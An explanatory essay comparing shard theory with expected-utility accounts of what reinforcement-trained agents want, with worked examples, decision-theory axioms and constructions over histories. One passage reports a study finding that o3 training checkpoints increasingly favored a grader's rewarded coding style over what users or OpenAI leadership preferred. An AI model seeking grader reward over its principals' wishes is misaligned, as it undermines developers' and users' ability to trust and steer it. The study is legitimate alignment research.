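# Shards versus utility functions as accounts of a learned agent's motivations

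## What is a shard, and what is a utility function?

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how training shapes the motivations of a learning system, whether a child or an artificial neural network. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in a 2022 essay, "The shard theory of human values". They propose that an agent that has learned from rewards ends up with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each strong in some situations and weak in others. An older account, from decision theory, gives the agent a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. On this account, the agent prefers whichever option has the highest expected number, in every situation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this account its standard form in the 1940s.

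The two accounts lead to different expectations about advanced AI. When Daniel Filan introduced an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP in 2023, he asked whether superhuman systems would ruthlessly optimize one coherent utility function or have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The comparison is a little awkward because a shard is a mechanism, while a utility function, at least in the theorem that made it famous, is a summary of preferences.

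### Reward and what it leaves behind

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, a number called the reward arrives, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that the computations that led to high reward become more likely to run again in similar circumstances. (Working out which computations deserve the credit goes by the name of credit assignment.) The product is a policy: a rule, deterministic or random, that takes the agent from what it has seen and done to its next action. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind for neural networks, each action changes the network's parameters by

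learning rate × reward that followed × gradient of log π(action | history)

where π(action | history) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and the gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters so as to raise that probability fastest. Reward is only a multiplier here. It determines how hard the update pushes, and nothing in the formula puts a representation of reward, or a desire for it, inside the network.

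That last point matters a lot to Pope and Turner. People easily confuse reward functions with utility functions because both assign numbers to things, but reward shapes the agent during training, while a utility function ranks outcomes for the agent. What the agent ends up wanting is a separate question, which Pope and Turner try to answer with the juice story.

### The baby and the juice pouch

The story starts with a baby whose brain has a hard-wired circuit that releases reward when sugar reaches the tongue. The baby knows nothing about juice, but while waving its arms around, it happens to grab a pouch of it and bring it to its mouth. The sugar triggers the circuit, and credit assignment strengthens the brain activity that came just before, which was roughly "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it". At this stage the baby has little more than a reflex, which does nothing when the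 pouch is out of sight.

Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will sense next. Pope said on AXRP that most human cognition grows out of this kind of prediction, with a little reinforcement to steer it. The predictions add up to a world model, an internal picture of where things are and what will happen to them. Suppose the pouch is behind the baby. The baby turns, perhaps by accident, sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. This time the computations that ran before the reward include the world model's record of a pouch behind the baby, so the reward strengthens a link from that record to turning around. A belief about where the juice is can now trigger juice-seeking even when the baby can't see the pouch.

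An older child can also plan. The child can imagine walking to the kitchen and opening the fridge, and use a world model to predict the result, even if the child has never taken that route to that fridge. When the child follows such a plan and gets juice, reward strengthens the tendency to favor plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice. The old reflex also remains, and can still be triggered when the pouch is within reach.

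By this time the child has other learned influences. Suppose it also enjoys the company of a friend, who is out in the garden. The child can't go both ways at once, so it has to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner call this process bidding. When the juice shard is active, it raises the probability of plans that lead to juice according to the world model, and it may lower the probability of plans that don't. The friend shard does the same for plans that lead to the friend. "Bidding" refers to how these influences add up or cancel out in the choice of a plan, without specifying how the brain or a network combines them.

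They define a shard of value as "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". The juice shard therefore includes all the computations that juice rewards built up, from the grabbing reflex to the bias in planning, and it is strongest in situations like the ones in which it formed. They use "value" to mean a contextual influence on decisions, so an agent values juice if something inside it steers it toward juice when circumstances activate that influence. They do not regard most shards as full agents with their own world models, and think a typical shard optimizes about as much as a thermostat does.

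A shard's "context" consists of the inputs that reach it inside the agent and determine how strongly it is active. The agent's surroundings affect those inputs, but so do its memories, thirst and current thoughts. Two children at the same kitchen table can therefore be in different contexts if one of them has just remembered the juice in the fridge.

The story is an illustration, and nobody ran it as an experiment. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans*, a 2024 review of the psychology and neuroscience of learning, found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles well-established kinds of learning such as conditioning. But it also found that shard theory does not address top-down influences on learning, which may make human values less local than the story suggests. For example, if an adult tells a child that the pouch has gone bad and the child loses interest in it everywhere at once,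 then some changes in a value don't require a reward in the right situation.

A more specific problem with applying this story to language models is that they have read about reward and graders before their reinforcement learning begins. The baby comes to want juice and not reward because it has no idea that its reward circuit exists, so it has no thoughts about the circuit for credit assignment to strengthen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain style of Python code while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the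 alternative. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model is motivated by what the grader rewards, each copy should favor the style its grader prefers, and the gap between the copies measures how strong that motivation is.

The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between parties other than the grader stayed small. So training can build an influence around something very close to reward, at least in a system that already has the concept. This seems compatible with the mechanism in the juice story, since reward strengthens whatever computations are running, and these can include thoughts about the grader. But it undercuts the expectation that the resulting shards will be about juice rather than reward. Turner has since conceded that in his 2022 reasoning he overlooked the knowledge pretrained models already have. The measurement does not distinguish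 a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

### Utility functions

Decision theory starts with preferences and identifies the conditions under which numbers can represent them. To represent preferences between risky options, the numbers must contain more information than a ranking. Suppose we know only how someone ranks four prizes, and we label them 0, 2, 4 and 5 from worst to best. A coin flip between the prizes labeled 2 and 4 averages 3, and a coin flip between those labeled 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If we relabel the top prize 10, the ranking stays the same, but the second coin flip now has the higher average, 5 instead of 2.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this example to explain that averages of such labels carry no information about what the person would choose.

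Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution was to look at preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They put four conditions, or axioms, on those preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Ties are fine, but "I can't compare them" is not.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. (An agent that breaks this rule may be open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards.)
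- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B. Nothing is so terrible that a small enough chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain. This may sound wrong when the terrible thing is death, but people do cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a given chance of B, with some third thing C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A with C otherwise. The part that both lotteries share makes no difference.

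The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here p(o) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome o, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

In the encyclopedia's example, someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can assign utilities by setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. By continuity, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. In a lottery with even chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence allows us to replace Bangkok with its equivalent gamble, which gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is also 3/8, half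 of Bangkok's 3/4 plus half of Amsterdam's 0. Most of the proof consists of two steps. The same substitution turns any lottery over the three cities into a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and a person who prefers Cardiff will want the gamble with the higher chance of it.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have been 4, and every choice would have stayed the same. In general, u and a × u + b represent the same preferences for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. So the scale and the zero point are meaningless, and so is a claim that one agent's utility for juice is larger than another's.

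It's important not to read too much into the result. The theorem guarantees that a suitable u exists, which is not the same as finding u somewhere in the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make this point about a related theorem by Leonard Savage: the utilities that one derives from preferences need not be the agent's actual desires, and some other formula might fit its decision-making psychology better. (The note goes on to suggest that the expected utility reading still looks like the best explanation of such preferences. For a person that may be reasonable. For a trained network one can open it up and check.)

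The theorem also leaves open what counts as an outcome, and an example from the economist Maurice Allais shows how much can depend on this. A hundred tickets are in a hat. Option one pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. Option two pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100, and nothing on ticket 1. Many people take the sure $2,400. But if the payment on tickets 35 to 100 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble for $2,500. This violates independence, because the removed payment was the same in both options, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both choices. But perhaps winning nothing feels worse when a sure $2,400 was on offer. If we count "nothing, after turning down a sure thing" as a different outcome from plain "nothing", the violation disappears. The philosopher John Broome treats preferences that appear to break transitivity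 in a similar way. If the context of a choice changes how the agent perceives an option, he says, the description of the option should reflect that.

### States and histories

For an agent that acts over time, the natural candidates for outcomes are states and histories. A state is a snapshot of the world at one time, and a history is the complete sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Suppose a robot starts at zero on a line and takes ten steps, each to the left or right. It can finish in 11 different places, but there are 1,024 possible walks, 252 of which end back at zero. A utility function over final positions has to give all 252 the same number, while one over histories can give the top score to only the walk that alternates left and right, starting with left.

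*Consequentialism & corrigibility* makes nearly the same distinction, separating preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences. For example, "I want to end up at zero" is a preference over future states, but "I want to get there without ever stepping left twice in a row" is not.

The theorem also works for histories. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), preferences over lotteries on a finite set of trajectories (another word for histories) satisfy the four axioms exactly when they come from a function that assigns each trajectory a number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states the theorem for histories too, and adds that turning such a utility function into a reward the agent collects as it goes can be impractical. The reward at each step may depend on everything that has happened so far,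 and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience requires an additional axiom. A utility function over histories is therefore flexible enough to fit any behavior that shards might produce, but it can be unwieldy.

### Bidding and grading

Pope and Turner contrast values with utility functions on two points, one of which is what each does with an option. A utility function grades an outcome by assigning it a number, but other processes have to generate the options and compare the grades. A shard acts earlier by bidding, which means that it helps determine which plans the agent considers and pushes for some of them, and it need not have a grade for a plan that never comes up.

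Pope's later remarks complicate this. On AXRP he described human values as having two parts. One is a bias in which plans occur to people at all. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of the fire crew carrying her out, not of an explosion throwing her body clear, although both would get her out. The other is the ability to compare several plans or outcomes and judge one better than another, which is grading in the ordinary sense. So the shard theorists' claim is better put as saying that a person's values have already shaped the list of options by the time any grading starts, not that people never grade options.

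A shard's influence also depends on context, while a utility function stays fixed. A utility maximizer can still want juice more when thirsty, because "juice when thirsty" and "juice when full" can be different outcomes with different utilities. But once the outcomes are defined, each keeps its utility whatever the agent is looking at or thinking about when it chooses. With a shard, putting the pouch on the table in front of the child can strengthen the pull toward juice, even if the child expects exactly the same drink as before.

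## How do the two accounts differ about the same agent?

A hypothetical agent has only two shards, one for juice and one for a friend's company. It must choose between two plans for tomorrow. Option X brings 3 juices and 1 hour with the friend, and option Y brings 1 juice and 2 hours with the friend. The agent may be in the kitchen or the park when it decides. The juice shard is stronger in the kitchen because most of the agent's past juice rewards came there, and the friend shard is stronger in the park.

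Pope and Turner leave open how shards combine, but we need a rule to calculate which plan the agent chooses. The simplest is a weighted sum. A plan's total is its number of juices times the current strength of the juice shard, plus its number of hours times the current strength of the friend shard, and the agent takes the plan with the higher total. We set the weights on (juice, hours) to (2, 1) in the kitchen and (1, 3) in the park.

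| Where the agent decides | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 | X |
| Park | 1×3 + 3×1 = 6 | 1×1 + 3×2 = 7 | Y |

Swapping X for Y means giving up two juices to gain an hour with the friend. In the kitchen, the agent values that hour at half a juice, so it prefers not to swap. In the park, it values the hour at three juices, so it prefers to swap. Only this exchange rate affects its choices. If both weights were five times higher in the park than in the kitchen, the shards would be far more active in the park, but the agent would make the same choices in both places.

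With the weights in the table, though, no single utility function over juice and hours fits. It would have to give X a higher number than Y to explain the kitchen, and Y a higher number than X to explain the park. This goes for every function of the two quantities, however complicated. The one escape is to say that the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and that the room merely breaks the tie. We can rule that out by making the winning option a little worse. If we take half a juice away from X, the agent still picks it in the kitchen, 6 to 4. If we take half a juice away from Y, the agent still picks it in the park, 6.5 to 6. Assuming that more juice is always better, a single function u would have to satisfy

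u(3, 1) > u(2.5, 1) ≥ u(1, 2) > u(0.5, 2) ≥ u(3, 1)

which makes u(3, 1) greater than itself.

### Three meanings of "it has a utility function"

People can mean quite different things when they say that an agent has a utility function, and Turner has complained of not knowing which internal structure they have in mind.

In the least demanding sense, saying that an agent has a utility function is an as-if description: its choices are the ones that would maximize some utility function, whatever happens inside it. Almost anything passes this test if we are free to choose what counts as an outcome. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) points out that even a bottle cap passes. Its objective assigns 1 to whatever the bottle cap in fact does and 0 to everything else. No single utility function over juice and hours fits all of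 the two-shard agent's choices, but its choices in the kitchen maximize 2 × juice + hours, and its choices in the park maximize juice + 3 × hours.

A predictive description is the claim that a fairly simple utility function predicts the agent's choices well, including in new situations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition of this kind by MacDermott and colleagues. On that definition, a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by supposing that it is optimizing for cheese. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives a more ordinary reason to talk this way: when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. (*Math for AI safety* also treats a precise definition of "goal" as something the field still needs.)

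How well a utility function predicts the agent's choices depends on where one tests it. Someone who had watched the two-shard agent only in the kitchen could work out the utility function 2 × juice + hours. They would then correctly predict that a new option with 2 juices and 4 hours, which scores 8, beats X, but they would get the choice between X and Y wrong in the park. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behavior can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent generalizes perfectly to new environments. Shard theorists doubt roughly that assumption.

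A mechanistic description is a claim about the computations that produce the choices. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. We can't tell from behavior alone whether a system does this. For example, we could build a cruder agent that takes the option with more juice in the kitchen and the option with more hours in the park. It would choose between X and Y exactly as the two-shard agent does, without computing any score. But if we offer both agents X or the new option, 2 juices and 4 hours, in the kitchen, the two-shard agent takes the new option and the cruder one takes X.

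That is one reason to care about mechanisms even if one only wants to predict behavior. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which from its training runs. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two goals would lead it to different objects.

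Shard theorists accept the as-if description. Pope said on AXRP that one can view anything as maximizing a utility function, even rocks and bricks. They deny the mechanistic description, at least if it means that a typical trained agent contains one fixed objective and searches for whatever satisfies it best. They are also skeptical of the predictive description, since Pope expects that any utility function extracted from a human brain would be extremely complicated. I would put less weight on this last point for simple agents. Describing the two-shard agent takes only two exchange rates and a rule for which one applies in each room, and whether that counts as "a fairly simple utility function" depends partly on how one measures simplicity.

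Pope adds that even an explicit objective inside a network would not have to be a goal in the ordinary sense. For some networks, researchers can derive an energy function, a formula whose minimum gives the network's output, and replace the network with an optimizer that minimizes this function and behaves identically. But the function is not about juice, friends, or anything else in a world model, and reading it would reveal no more about the network's preferences than reading the raw weights. Pope expects defenders of expected utility to reply that a utility function has to be about things in the agent's world model. The reply seems fair, and it makes the mechanistic description harder to satisfy, because the agent needs both a search and an objective that concerns outcomes it represents.

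### Consequences and coherence

An agent made of shards can still plan. In an exchange about a maze-solving network and predictions about stronger agents, Turner distinguished making decisions based on modeled consequences, which shard agents can do, from running a fairly crisp search to optimize one objective that stays fixed across situations. The two-shard agent predicts how much juice and company each plan will bring and chooses based on those predictions in both rooms, but it weighs the consequences differently in each room.

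A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong used the name "strong coherence" for what such an agent lacks. Informally, a strongly coherent system has final goals that never change. More formally, its decisions are well described as approximating

chosen action = argmax over a of Σ p(s | a) × u(s)

Here p(s | a) is the probability of state s if the agent takes action a, u is a single fixed utility function over states, and "argmax" picks the action with the largest sum. A state, such as a snapshot of the world tomorrow night, may not include where the agent was when it decided. If it doesn't, u can't rank the results of X and Y one way for decisions made in the kitchen and the other way for decisions made in the park.

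Strong coherence concerns how well a description predicts an agent's behavior, while Turner's crisp search is a mechanism. An agent could be strongly coherent without any internal search if its reflexes tracked one utility function closely enough. A program could also search exhaustively every time and still lack strong coherence, if it loaded one objective in the kitchen and another in the park. One critic of shard theory thinks it silly to deny that an agent which switches between such regimes is an expected utility maximizer. That label may be right, but someone who had learned only the agent's kitchen objective would still mispredict its behavior in the park.

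Lacking strong coherence may or may not be a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide from its use in economics as an account of how they do. The two-shard agent is a counterexample only to claims about how agents do decide. Whether training or reflection would push it toward strong coherence is a separate question.

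### The shopper who avoids the sweets aisle

An agent that knows its weights change has a reason to interfere with its own later choices. Suppose the two-shard agent is in the kitchen but will be in the park when it has to decide. It can foresee that it will pick Y, which scores 4 by its kitchen weights, while X scores 7. It would therefore give up as much as 1.5 juices to commit to X now, since X with 1.5 fewer juices also scores 4.

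Pope and Turner's 2022 essay illustrates this with a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. They argue that the detour makes no sense for someone who maximizes a fixed combination of sweets, leisure and health. Suppose a bag of sweets adds 2 in enjoyment and subtracts 3 in health, and going around the aisle subtracts 0.5 in leisure. The maximizer walks down the aisle without buying the sweets and ends up with 0, compared with −0.5 for the detour. If the sweets subtracted only 1 in health, the maximizer would buy them. The detour is never the better choice, because the aisle only adds an option that the shopper can decline.

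Suppose instead that seeing the sweets raises their pull from 2 to 5. In the aisle, buying scores 5 − 3 = 2, so the shopper buys. At the entrance, the pull is still 2, so the shopper scores the foreseen purchase at 2 − 3 = −1 and prefers the detour, which scores −0.5. On AXRP, Pope made the same argument about people who hide Oreos from themselves. Hiding them would be pointless if the utilities of Oreos and fitness were fixed. But the shards that are active when someone thinks abstractly about their health can lead them to avoid seeing the Oreos, which would activate a competing shard.

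Economists have a reply to this. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. They let this person rank menus, meaning the sets of options from which the person will later choose. A menu with only the vegetarian dish can then be better than a menu with both dishes, even though the second menu contains everything in the first. The value of a menu A is

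U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

where u ranks the options in the absence of temptation and v measures how tempting each one is. At lunchtime the person picks the option with the highest u + v. The value of the menu is then the u of that option minus a cost of self-control, which is the amount by which the most tempting option exceeds the chosen one in v.

The shopper fits this formula if going without sweets has a u and a v of 0, and buying them has a u of −1, as at the entrance, and a v of 3, the extra pull in the aisle. With both options available, the shopper buys, because u + v is 2 for buying and 0 for going without. That menu is worth 2 − 3 = −1. The menu without sweets is worth 0, or −0.5 after the cost of the detour, so the shopper takes the detour. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, no preference has changed between the entrance and the aisle.

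The two accounts predict different behavior when the temptation is mild. Suppose the aisle adds only 0.8 to the pull of the sweets. For the shopper with shards, the net pull toward buying in the aisle is 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, so the shopper doesn't buy and has no reason to take a detour. Gul and Pesendorfer's shopper wouldn't buy either, but resisting lowers utility by 0.8 and the detour lowers it by only 0.5, so this shopper still takes the detour. A shard theorist could explain the detour by adding a shard that steers away from the strain of resisting. Observing shoppers who take the detour under mild temptation would therefore count against this simple version of the shard account, but not much against shard theory as a whole.

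The menu account also has limits. Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula by applying the usual axioms to menus and adding set betweenness, the axiom that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu that combines them ranks between the two. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptation might build up, in which case a shop with both sweets and cakes could be worse for the shopper than a shop with either alone.

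Their reply changes the objects that the shopper ranks. Pope and Turner are right that no fixed utility function over sweets, leisure and health produces the detour, but a fixed utility function over menus does. The economists are therefore right that the shopper acts as if maximizing a fixed utility function, but this doesn't show what mechanism produces the behavior. When the person always gives in to temptation, Gul and Pesendorfer's model implies the same behavior as an older model by Strotz, in which the person's preferences change over time. The models still differ on whether removing the temptation makes the person better off. It clearly does in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, while in Strotz's the later self loses something it wanted.

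Gul and Pesendorfer later argued for "mindless economics", the view that two theories are the same if they imply the same choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, a claim about what produces the shopper's detour has more content than a claim that the detour will happen, even if we have observed only detours so far.

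However, ranking menus does not help with the two-shard agent, because the agent faces the same menu, X or Y, in the kitchen and in the park. A fixed u + v can't strictly favor X in one place and Y in the other, so a utility function that fits this agent has to include the location in what it ranks.

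## Can every set of shards be redescribed as maximizing a utility function over histories?

A set of shards can be redescribed this way if it always produces the same action after the same past. A history records where the agent was and what it did there, so a utility function over histories can favor one action in the kitchen and another in the park. It can also favor any other pattern of behavior, and the proof takes only a few lines. The redescription is harder when the agent chooses at random, or when its choices depend on something that the history leaves out.

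### The construction

We can write a history as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, ..., oₙ, aₙ, where each o is an observation and each a is the action that the agent takes next. A deterministic policy π picks one action for every situation, where a situation is everything the agent has seen and done so far. For any such policy, we define

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one π would take at that point, and 0 otherwise

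The claim is that π maximizes the expected value of U in every environment.

If the agent follows π, every action in every possible history is the one π would take, even if the environment is random. Each possible history therefore has a utility of 1, so the expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because U never exceeds 1. If the agent follows some other policy, its expected utility is the probability that it never departs from π. This probability equals 1 only if the two policies agree in every situation the agent has some chance of reaching, which completes the proof.

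The argument requires only that π always take the same action after the same past, so there must be a fixed rule for breaking ties. It doesn't matter whether the shards add up their bids, multiply them, or let the strongest shard take over.

For example, suppose the two-shard agent gets to choose between X and Y once in the kitchen and then once more in the park. It takes X in the kitchen and Y in the park, so U looks like this:

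| Kitchen | Park | Total juices | Total hours | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| X | Y | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | X | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | Y | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The second and third histories contain the same amounts of juice and company, but U gives them different numbers, which no function of those totals could do. If a coin flip decided whether the kitchen or the park came first, there would be eight histories, and U would give 1 to two of them: X in the kitchen followed by Y in the park, and Y in the park followed by X in the kitchen. The agent would still get 1 however the coin landed.

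*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points to why this construction doesn't need all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A history includes the agent's actions, so the lotteries produced by two different actions have no histories in common. In the Allais example, people violated independence because both options contained the same payment on the same tickets. An agent that chooses between actions, with histories as outcomes, never faces a choice like that. Any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of histories can then be represented by numerical utilities, and averaging extends those utilities to lotteries.

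### When a deviation pays

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a slightly different version of the construction, in which the agent collects utility as it goes. After history h, action a earns

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take a after h, and 0 otherwise

and the agent's total is the sum over all time steps. Shah noted that an earlier paper contained a similar construction. In that paper, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists for whatever behavior a user might want. They let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves well, and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far was in H.

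Krueger pointed out in a comment to Shah that the two versions are not equivalent. Under Shah's version, an agent that departs from the policy misses one point but can earn more afterward. Suppose choosing Y in the park means going home with the friend and ending the day, while choosing X leaves time for three more choices. The two-shard agent chooses Y, so it matches its policy twice and ends the day with 2 points. An agent that chose X would miss a point in the park, but it could then match the policy on the three remaining choices and finish with 4. The two-shard agent therefore does not maximize the function meant to describe it.

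Krueger's correction is that an agent that deviates even once must lose all later utility. The 0/1 function above has this property, because one wrong action sets the value of the whole history to 0. Shah agreed and explained that the original version assumed an interaction that never ends. In that case, no action can make the history longer, so the agent can't gain extra utility by deviating.

Another way to fix the problem is to count departures instead of matches:

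U(history) = −(number of actions that differ from the one π would take)

Following π scores 0, the maximum, and the agent no longer benefits from a longer day. This version also handles slips better. Suppose somebody jogs the agent's arm in the kitchen and the agent ends up with Y. The 0/1 function already gives that history 0, so it ranks X and Y in the park equally. The penalty function still ranks Y higher in the park, and the two-shard agent would in fact choose Y there.

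### Agents that choose at random

Pope and Turner describe bids as raising or lowering the probability of plans, so an agent made of shards might not be deterministic at all. Suppose a variant of the two-shard agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its score. In the kitchen, where X scores 7 and Y scores 4, it takes X with probability 7/11, or about 64% of the time. If the two resulting histories have utilities u(X) and u(Y), the policy's expected utility is

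7/11 × u(X) + 4/11 × u(Y)

If u(X) and u(Y) differ, the agent would do better by always taking the option with the higher utility. The 64% policy is optimal only if the two are equal, in which case every other policy is also optimal, including always taking Y. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the general point that, because expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and an optimal random policy gives inferior actions zero probability.

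The same is true of longer histories if the agent has perfect recall, meaning that it remembers everything it has seen and done. A random policy then behaves exactly as if the agent picked a complete deterministic plan at random at the start and followed it. This is a version of Kuhn's theorem in game theory. The policy's expected utility is the average over the plans it might pick, so it reaches the maximum only if each of those plans does. If the policy gives every action some chance in every situation, it might pick any possible plan. Such a policy can be optimal only if all plans have the same expected utility.

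A random policy maximizes some utility function over histories, because it maximizes the function that gives every history the same number. But every other policy maximizes that function too. We can find a function that only the agent's behavior maximizes if its policy is deterministic, but not if its policy is random and it has perfect recall.

Perfect recall is a restrictive assumption here. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) considers a driver who will come to 35 stop signs. A police officer is watching each sign with probability 0.1 and a ticket costs 20, so skipping a sign costs 2 on average. Stopping wears out the car at a compounding rate, so K stops cost 1.1 to the power K. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3, which costs about 27.1, but the driver has to keep count. A driver with no memory of earlier signs has only two deterministic policies: always stopping, which costs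 about 28.1, and always skipping, which costs about 71. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 costs this driver about 27.4 on average, which is better than either.

So a forgetful agent's random policy can be strictly better than any deterministic policy it can carry out. In another of Icard's examples, an agent with only two memory states has to guess whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. After 500 flips, the best deterministic agent is barely better than chance, while one that sometimes switches its guess at random is right at least 77% of the time. An agent made of shards may well have limited memory, so its randomness could be optimal in this sense, but we would have to specify what it can remember before we could say what it maximizes.

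One can also rescue random policies by changing what the agent maximizes. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the agent gets a bonus for spreading out its choices, equal to a constant λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which is −Σ p log p. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the rewards under which a given random policy is optimal. The simplest is

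r(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s)

where s is the current state. For the 64% policy, with λ set to 1, this gives a reward of log(7/11), or about −0.45, for X and log(4/11), or about −1.01, for Y. Always taking X scores −0.45, with no entropy bonus. A fair coin flip has an average reward of −0.73 and a bonus of 0.69, for a total of −0.04. The 64% policy scores exactly 0, and every other probability scores less.

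*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) reaches a similar result for language models, which usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It concludes that a language model is always optimal for some reward function over tokens when the objective includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As in the 0/1 construction, one can start with any policy, here a random one, and work backwards to a reward.

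These agents no longer maximize expected utility over histories, though. The entropy bonus depends on the probabilities of all the actions the agent might have taken, but the history contains only the one it took. An agent with this objective strictly prefers a 64% chance of X, and otherwise Y, to getting either one for certain, which violates the independence axiom. The reward isn't unique either. Belomestny and colleagues show that adding certain terms that depend on the current and next states doesn't change the optimal policy, so picking out one reward requires a further criterion.

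### What the history leaves out

A shard's context can include internal states such as thirst, but a utility function over histories can often account for these because the history determines them. For example, if an agent's thirst depends only on what it has drunk and how far it has walked, its history determines how thirsty it is. Similarly, a neural network with fixed weights, a known starting state and no random noise will always be in the same internal state after the same history.

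But suppose the agent's thirst also depends on the overnight temperature of its room, which it never observes. It is thirsty in the park on three days out of ten, and takes X on those days and Y on the others. Two days can then have identical histories but end in different choices. Judged by the history alone, the agent appears to take X at random 30% of the time, and no utility function over histories makes that policy uniquely optimal.

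We can fix this by adding thirst to the history. We then assign utility 1 to histories in which the agent takes X in the park when thirsty and Y when not, and the proof works as before. This also works for a truly random agent if we add the output of its randomizing device to the history. For example, a language model that samples its words becomes deterministic once we include the random numbers the sampler drew.

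This changes the kind of description we are giving, because the history now includes facts about the agent's internal state as well as what it saw and did. Someone who can't measure the agent's thirst can't use the new function to predict what it will do in the park. If researchers edit a network's activations between two steps, they have to include the edit in the history too.

### Adding up the shards' own scores

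The 0/1 function ignores everything we know about juice and friendship. A more natural candidate is a context-indexed utility function, whose values depend on the context in which the agent obtains an outcome. For the two-shard agent, we can use the scores from the shards themselves:

u(outcome, kitchen) = 2 × juices + hours

u(outcome, park) = juices + 3 × hours

and add them up over the history. The four histories in the table then score 13, 14, 10 and 11. The highest score goes to X in the kitchen and Y in the park, as it should. Unlike the 0/1 function, this one also ranks the other three histories, and it applies to new options without any need to look up what the agent does with them.

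A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining several preferences into one complicates treating the shards this way. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) discusses the theorem. Suppose the separate preferences and the combined one all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the combined preference is indifferent between two options whenever all the separate ones are. Then the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant, with the same weights in every context.

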